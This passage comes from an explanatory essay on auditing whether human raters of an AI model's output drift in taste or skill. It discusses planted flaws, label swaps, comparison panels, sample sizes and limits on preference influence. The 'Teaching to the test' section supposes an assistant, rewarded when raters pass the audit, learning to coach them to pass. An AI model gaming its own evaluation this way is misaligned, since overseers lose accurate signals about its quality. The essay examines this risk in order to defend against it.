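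Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI and found no lasting gain or loss. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres fell from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the study does not exclude a substantial loss. It also had no comparison group, and more of its patients in the last phase came because of symptoms.

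### Planted flaws and swapped labels

The frozen set shows whether verdicts have changed. To find out whether they have improved, the auditor needs items of known quality, and can make them by introducing a flaw into a good answer, such as a contradiction or a missing warning.

Researchers have done this with scientific papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study that asked 607 reviewers to judge papers, each with nine major errors that the researchers had added. Reviewers found 2.6 on average. *Keep calm and carry on* describes the same study and gives a range of 2.6 to 3.0 across the three papers. If the company's raters were that poor at the start, their scores would have little room to fall, and the audit could miss a real decline.

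Flaws that are too easy to catch cause the opposite problem. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and AI models immediately caught the first, basic versions. Making the errors harder to catch required deleting text as well as altering it, so that a careful reader would notice something missing. The study did not measure false alarms, but an audit must, because a rater who rejects everything would catch every flaw. Each frozen answer therefore needs a flawed version and a version with a harmless change of similar size, as in the invariance and sensitivity test for automated judges.

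Someone also has to confirm that each flaw is a real one. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one original and one with an inserted flaw, and chose the sounder one without knowing which was which. They then learned what the flaw was and rated it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. This order is sensible because a reviewer who already knows about a flaw will easily agree that it is obvious. For the company's audit, the reviewers should come from outside both panels.

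*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a small randomized trial in medical education, is a close precedent for combining planted flaws with a comparison group. Trainee doctors reviewed five papers with ten deliberate errors each. The first and last papers both reported randomized trials, so the researchers could compare the quality of the trainees' reviews of the two. The trial tested mentoring, though, and using its method to test the effects of a year's exposure to an AI assistant is a proposal.

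Swapping the labels would show how much of the raters' approval depends on the assistant's name. The auditor would give every rater the same answer, labeled as the assistant's for some, as a rival system's or a person's for others, and unlabeled for the rest. Haverals and Martin never mentioned AI to participants who saw no labels, which made the experiment's purpose harder for those participants to guess.

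An unlabelled control group helps show whether a label raises or lowers ratings. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated arguments under different source labels. Among the 415 who correctly identified their label, the average rating was 3.90 for "human", 3.14 for "AI" and 3.02 in a control condition. The gap between the two labels seems to be mostly a bonus for human authorship, though without the control it would look like a penalty for AI. According to the paper's title, labels biased people more than they biased language models, the reverse of what Haverals and Martin found for literary style.

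Labels can have large effects on automated judges too. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that text by Anthropic's Claude scored 60 per cent under its true label and 18 per cent when labelled as Google's Gemini. The audit would measure label effects before and after long exposure to one system, which none of these studies did.

### Other authors and a worse assistant

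The raters should also judge answers by other AI systems and by people, with and without planted flaws. If they have learned to recognise quality, they should find more faults in those answers too, although the beer studies suggest that such skills often don't transfer. If they have only grown fond of the assistant's style, they should mainly approve of text that shares it. The auditor could test this by rewriting weak answers in the assistant's style and strong ones in a different style. This proposed test is necessary because experienced users can often recognise AI text whatever its label.

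The last step exposes people to deliberately worse output, as in the comparison of good and bad paintings. For several weeks, randomly chosen raters use a version of the assistant that writes in the same manner but makes more mistakes. If their approval of the manner rises as much as it does among raters who use the normal version, familiarity is the likely cause.

Glickman and Sharot did something similar with simple algorithms. Their participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, again answering before they saw the algorithm's estimate. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm, and their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points when they worked with a biased one. Chen and colleagues would add a delayed follow-up to their proposed experiment with stronger and weaker AI systems, to see how long the effect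 lasts. A company that tries this should tell the raters afterwards and keep their scores out of the assistant's training data.

### A panel that gets steadier and worse

In this invented example, 20 raters work with the assistant for a year and 20 others score people's writing. D-prime is calculated from how often the raters reject flawed answers and how often they reject the untouched versions.

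| Measure | Exposed, before | Exposed, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve untouched answers | 80% | 85% | 79% | 78% | +6 points |
| Reject flawed versions | 55% | 30% | 54% | 57% | −28 points |
| D-prime, assistant's answers | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| D-prime, people's answers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
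| Stability | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.62 | +0.14 |
| Agreement | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.37 | +0.19 |

The exposed raters now distinguish flawed answers from sound ones only about half as well as before, even though their scores look better on stability and agreement. By the earlier formulas, shared taste has grown from 35 to 55 per cent of the variation in their scores, and noise has shrunk from 40 to 25 per cent. Leniency alone cannot explain the raters' lost ability to tell the answers apart. If they still saw flaws as clearly and had only lowered their standard, they would reject about 47 per cent of the flawed versions instead of 30.

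The raters still notice flaws in people's writing, so they have not become careless in general. Either they like the assistant's manner so much that they overlook its faults, or they have learned that it is usually right and check it less. Checking less may be sensible, like Ines's trust in the colour of a wine. To tell these apart, the auditor could warn the raters that half of the items in the next batch contain a flaw. If their d-prime recovers, they can still see the flaws and had stopped looking. If it doesn't, they have probably lost some of their skill at noticing flaws.

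### How many repeats are enough

Blind replicates cost money, because the company pays for the same judgment twice. To tell apart a rater who repeats a share p of verdicts from one who repeats a share q, the auditor needs roughly this many repeated items from each:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to the usual test, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a rater who repeats 90 per cent of verdicts from one who repeats 70 per cent takes about 60 repeats each, and telling 80 per cent from 70 takes about 290 each. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* averaged between seven and eight repeats each, which is enough to estimate the group's consistency but far too few to rank its members.

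A small number of repeats can mislead a manager. Suppose each of 20 raters would repeat 75 per cent of verdicts in the long run. If the company gives each rater ten repeats, the group will probably include someone who repeats all ten verdicts and someone who repeats five or fewer. The manager might then promote one and dismiss the other, though their results differ only by chance.

The company should therefore compare panels rather than individuals. If 20 raters judge 40 repeated items each, the panel gives 800 repeats, enough to detect a gap of about 6 points between two panels. A difference-in-differences uses four measurements instead of two, so the smallest detectable effect rises to about 8.5 points. In practice it will be larger, because repeats by the same rater are not independent.

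In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues wanted to detect a rise from 30 to 35 per cent and planned 688 examinations per phase for each experience group. The formula gives about 1,370 per phase, which the planned study reaches only if the two groups are combined. Within either group, the study as planned had about an even chance of detecting such a change.

### Who is still unexposed?

Few people who might join a comparison panel have avoided AI. Even newcomers to Chatbot Arena seem to have brought standards formed elsewhere. A panel of people who have never used a chatbot may also be older or less interested in technology than the raters.

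The audit can still work if the panels differ in how much they have used this particular assistant. One group of raters could spend the year using the company's assistant while another uses a rival with a different manner, and each group would serve as the other's comparison. Or the company could randomly assign raters to start in January or July and use the July group as the comparison panel until they start. Neither design can detect habits that people pick up from every assistant, such as a taste for tidy summaries. Detecting those requires verdicts from people who had not yet picked them up, so companies have a reason to collect frozen verdicts now.

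An automated judge is easier to audit in this respect because the developer can save a copy before training the judge on the assistant's output, then use the copy as a fixed comparison panel. But the copy's original training text may already have included AI writing.

### Teaching to the test

If the company rewards the assistant when raters pass the audit, the assistant may learn to train raters to pass. It could raise both their stability and their agreement by teaching them all the same simple rule. It could also keep pointing out the kinds of flaw on the auditor's list. A single score is especially easy to satisfy, so the auditor should report invariance and sensitivity separately, as Chen and colleagues did in their test of automated judges. Doing well on both is harder to fake because the rater has to know which changes matter.

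The auditor should keep the items secret and introduce new kinds of flaw each year, written by people who do not work on the assistant. If raters improve only on last year's kinds, they have learned to pass the test. If they also catch unfamiliar flaws in other authors' work, the assistant has taught them to judge better, even if someone intended this as a way to pass.

General improvement of that kind seems hard to produce. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no clear effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied a lot between trials. A sudden rise in the raters' audit scores should therefore make the company suspicious. The audit also becomes harder to keep secret over time, since raters talk to one another and an assistant that sees their scores may infer what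 the auditor is testing.

### Merit that nobody can name

Tests that use planted flaws favour the qualities that critics have already put into words, because an auditor can insert a false date but not a lack of charm. Raters might become much better at recognising wit or tact without catching any more planted errors.

An auditor can test whether raters recognize quality without first defining it. One way is to collect early drafts and final versions by good writers and ask raters to choose the better one without knowing which came later. A revision is usually an improvement, even if the writer could not list what changed. For practical answers, the auditor can check the outcome, such as whether the code ran or the reader filled in the tax form correctly. Both kinds of item are proposals for this purpose. Comparing drafts also brings in the writer's own taste, and practical outcomes don't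 help in judging a poem.

New kinds of merit are even harder to audit. Suppose an assistant begins to answer some questions with a better question, and raters slowly realise that this helps people more than an answer would. The comparison panel would find the replies evasive. The exposed raters would agree only with one another and would accept answers that the old standard counts as incomplete. The audit results would be the same as if the raters had been conditioned.

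As with the film critics, the best available check is whether the raters separate good and bad examples within the new manner. If they see its merit, they should prefer a shrewd question to a clumsy one, and so should another exposed group that has never talked to them. The company could then spend a few hours showing the comparison panel good and bad examples side by side, much as Hume would show a critic a principle in a plain case. If that panel begins to rank new examples as the raters do, the manner probably has some merit. If not, the auditor should report that the result is unclear, because a few hours may be too little when Ines needed a year.

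### Limits on how far preferences may move

An audit finds a change in taste only after it has happened. Some researchers want to limit such changes beforehand. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat a person's preferences as something that develops during interaction with an AI system. They compare that development with what would happen under a *baseline*, some other way of treating the person:

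divergence at time t = distance between the expected preferences under the system and under the baseline

The system must then satisfy two limits:

sum of the divergences over the whole period ≤ B

divergence at each time ≤ D

B is a budget for total influence. Suppose the assistant moves its raters' taste by one unit. If this happens in the first month and lasts, the monthly divergences add up to 12 over a year. If the change is spread evenly over the year, they add up to 6.5. A budget of 10 would allow the gradual change but not the sudden one.

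Kanwal and Tran intend D to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person is from the baseline at each moment. A system could move someone the full distance D in the first month without exceeding the limit. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each month's divergence with the previous month's.

The formula also treats all changes in preference alike. Ines and Robert both went from disliking Barolo to loving it, so a limit strict enough to prevent Robert's conditioning would also prevent Ines's education.

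Kanwal and Tran partly address this through the choice of baseline, which may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. That choice can determine whether an assistant passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters approve 85 per cent of the frozen answers after a year with the assistant, 78 per cent after a year without it, and 84 per cent after a year with an experienced editor. If the limit is 5 points, the assistant exceeds it when the baseline is no assistant (7 points) but not when the baseline is the editor (1 point).

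Doing nothing is not a neutral baseline either. Kanwal and Tran point out that a person's existing preferences may reflect addiction or discrimination, and leaving those alone may be worse than changing them. They also criticise an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues to accept only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Inaction always meets that requirement, so a system that followed it would often do nothing.

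The audit could supply some of what the limits lack, because the comparison panel estimates the baseline and the planted flaws help show whether a change in taste came with better perception. A regulator or company could allow a larger budget when sensitivity to flaws holds steady or improves. But this would give developers another reason to optimise for the markers, so the auditor would need the same secrecy and new kinds of flaw.

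### Whether the person would want the change

Kanwal and Tran also require *reflective endorsement*, meaning that people looking back at the end of the period should not regret how their preferences developed. Robert would easily meet this requirement, since he loves Barolo and is glad his friends introduced him to it. But a conditioned preference can produce its own endorsement. Asking people in advance has the opposite weakness, because someone who has never properly heard a string quartet can't say much about whether learning to hear one would be worth a year.

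The markers can help show whether a rater's perception improved, but not whether the rater would endorse the change. People also misjudge what has influenced them. Glickman and Sharot's participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two had influenced them equally. A company that wants to know whether its raters endorse their new taste should therefore show them the audit results before asking. Ines might learn that her palate has become much sharper and still wish she could enjoy the house red. Robert might learn that he loves Barolo because of the dinners and be content with that.
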